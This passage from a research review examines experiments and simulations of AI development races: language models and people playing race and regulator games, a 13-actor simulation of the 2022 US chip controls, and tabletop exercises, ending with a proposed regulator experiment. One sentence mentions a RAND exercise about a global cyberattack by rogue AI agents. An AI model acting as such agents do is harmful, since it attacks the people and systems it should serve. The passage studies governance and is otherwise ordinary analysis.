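| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% | The maximum setback risk, for two of the three |

GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe moves almost exactly as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. That move accounted for 48% of what the statistical model used to predict people's choices and 7% of what it used to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This was much closer than people's behavior to the sharp change that the evolutionary model predicts.

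People also varied more than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while every run of the model fit one of two. Running one model many times would therefore be a poor substitute for testing many people.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Describing a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices a model made by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's taste for gambling, when measured, had almost no relation to how they played.

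A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. Stronger models may do much better, but researchers would need to check this before treating their choices as strategic.

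In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies, as one might expect it to from race models in which more competitors mean less safety. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is a weak test of those race models.

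Neither the human experiment nor its repetition includes a regulator, so they can show whether models with only AI developers describe how competitors behave, but not what happens when a government takes part.

### A regulator without a race

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) included a regulator in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*. They took the payoffs from the model by Alalawi and colleagues and had language models play a user, a developer and a regulator. Enforcing the rules reduced the regulator's payoff by 0.5 or 5, and the regulator could receive a reward for catching an unsafe developer. GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large did in others.

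In the original model, discerning users, who adopt AI only if its regulator enforces the rules, make enforcement worthwhile for the regulator at a cost of 0.5 but not at 5. When GPT-4o played the users, developers and regulators in single-round games with such users, they mostly cooperated at the lower cost, as predicted, but also tended to cooperate at the higher cost. With Mistral Large, users did not adopt AI, developers were unsafe and regulators did not enforce the rules at either cost, which matches the prediction only at the higher cost.

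Making users' trust depend on the regulator's record had opposite effects in the two models. A government that tested a policy on only one of them could confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

When regulators played by GPT-4o could earn a reward for catching unsafe developers, they enforced more often as more developers became unsafe, which resembles the inspection game. A model with a fixed detection probability can't reproduce this. Repeating the game also affected cooperation. Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and then became less so, while those played by Mistral Large cooperated less at first and more later.

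It is unclear why the models made these choices. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models combined the payoffs with information about real companies and regulators from their training data. A model might enforce a rule despite the cost because regulators enforce rules in many of the texts it was trained on. The cost of enforcement was also just a number in the instructions, so it may not have affected the model's choices the way a budget cut would affect an agency's. Each game also had only one developer, so that developer could not lose a race by being careful.

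### Thirteen actors and the 2022 chip controls

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulates governments and companies together. A language model plays each actor, using a profile built from public records such as lobbying disclosures and company filings. In one case study, 13 actors respond to the US chip controls of October 2022. They include the American and Chinese governments, chip companies and AI labs from both countries, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the European Union, India and Taiwan.

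The actors first argued about the controls for ten rounds, and their positions followed their interests more than their nationality:

| Position | Actors |
|---|---|
| Expand the controls | The two US political actors |
| Adjust them to allow more sales | Chip companies and labs in both countries, makers of chip equipment, TSMC, the EU and India |
| Keep them as they are | China's government and Taiwan |

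The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because they gave it a reason to build a domestic chip industry. The simulated Taiwanese government wanted Taiwan's factories to remain indispensable. American chip companies agreed with Chinese ones and disagreed with their own government, a division that a model with one player per country could not represent.

The actors rarely changed position in response to arguments. They did so once in 370 opportunities when the language model DeepSeek-V3 played them, and 13 times in 390 when Qwen2.5-72B did.

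Le and colleagues then let the actors propose joint projects. The actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor, and split into two rival blocs. One planned a secure Western chip supply, with a factory in Arizona closed to China, and the other planned large Chinese funds for domestic chips. American and Chinese companies that had agreed on what they wanted did not pursue it together.

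When the researchers told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both the US and Chinese sides. The actors agreed on deals such as a category of weaker chips that both sides could verify and trade, but they still did not trade the most advanced chips. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction, so the result is weak evidence of how willing real governments would be to cooperate. It does provide a list of bargains that negotiators could consider.

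The simulation also shows how companies might influence a government. When the simulated US executive acted alone, it tightened the controls. The American chip companies then offered the executive data on China's progress with substitutes and help in lobbying allies, in return for faster licences and legal protection for weaker chips. The executive then committed to adjusting the controls instead of tightening them.

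These results are hard to treat as predictions, because the language models' training data probably covered what happened after 2022. Le and colleagues tested three other models on six policy outcomes from 2023 onwards. Each showed knowledge of at least one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed knowledge of all six. The simulated Chinese government's interest in self-reliance fits Beijing's later decision to keep out most H200 chips, but China's interest in self-reliance was already well known when the models were trained.

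Simulating each actor separately did not improve predictions either. Le and colleagues tested predictions of which groups would gain and which would lose from a wider set of policies. A single model that considered all the groups together scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 if they could exchange messages for three rounds.

GPS-BENCH cannot show how governments affect the safety of a race. Its case study has no safety levels and no winner, and Le and colleagues did not run it without the governments for comparison.

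### Games in which people play governments

In tabletop exercises, people play both governments and AI developers. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game that usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. The creators also made an online version but find the board game more instructive.

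In another game, described by the space-industry publication Payload, five government officials play the heads of AI companies, while three people from the private sector play the Pentagon, Congress and the White House. In each of four rounds, tied to the annual defence bill, the companies decide what to invest in and the government players set policy and spending. Playing company heads could help officials understand why a company might resist a rule. But the players' goal is to beat China to a series of milestones, so the game can't show whether a government would choose to race.

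Some exercises have only government roles. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of Cabinet. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Most race models leave out the risk of blaming the wrong party, because they assume that everyone knows who caused a disaster.

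The main strength of these games is that participants can try things the designers did not think of, such as a deal between a lab and a foreign government. Players in a mathematical model can choose only from the options the modeller gives them. Officials who take part also bring experience that online volunteers and language models lack.

However, the games are poor tests of cause and effect. Facilitators typically decide what a move achieves, how fast AI improves and when a crisis occurs, and if they expect races to end badly, that may influence the outcome. Each game takes hours, so there are few of them, and every group of players is different. If a game ends in a treaty, researchers cannot tell whether the government teams caused it without running similar games that leave those teams out.

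### The experiment that is missing

Researchers could test the effect of a government by running the race experiment on human players with and without a paid regulator. Economists have already studied inspection games in the laboratory, so much of the method exists, but an inspector still has to be added to the race experiment.

Two companies would compete as before, but a third participant could inspect them and fine a company caught being unsafe. The regulator would pay for each inspection out of its own earnings. A setback would also have to cost the regulator and the rival company money, because otherwise neither would have much reason to fear one. Four versions would separate the possible effects:

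| Version | Who decides on inspections |
|---|---|
| No regulator | Nobody inspects |
| Fixed inspections | A computer inspects at random, as often on average as the human regulators do |
| Human regulator | A participant decides in every round |
| Committed regulator | A participant announces an inspection rate before the race and can't change it |

Comparing no regulator with fixed inspections would show how much the threat of a fine matters. Comparing fixed inspections with a human regulator would show what changes when the government makes its own decisions instead of being a fixed parameter. If companies behaved the same way under both, modellers could reasonably keep using a fixed detection probability. The committed regulator would test whether binding an inspector in advance improves compliance.

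The inspection game makes a prediction that experiments could test. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 3 pence and each unsafe choice it fails to inspect costs it an average of 10 pence. If each round were a separate inspection game, companies would be unsafe 30% of the time, compared with 56% to 64% in the race experiment with human players. As before, cheaper inspections should lower this rate, but a larger fine should not. These predictions might not hold in a race, because a company that is about to lose the prize may not care about a fine.

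The experiment would not be expensive. The 10% and 60% groups in the original human experiment differed by about 8 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 140 people playing companies in each version, and somewhat more because players in the same race influence each other. At no more than £7 per person, as in the original, payments would total several thousand pounds.

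Online volunteers playing for small sums are very different from officials who answer to a president, so the size of any effect would not carry over to real governments. The direction of the effect might, especially if it held when experienced regulators played. Researchers could then let the companies offer the regulator a share of their winnings, as a simple form of lobbying. Or they could pay the regulator a bonus if one particular company won, to test whether a regulator still inspects its own country's lab when it wants that lab to win.
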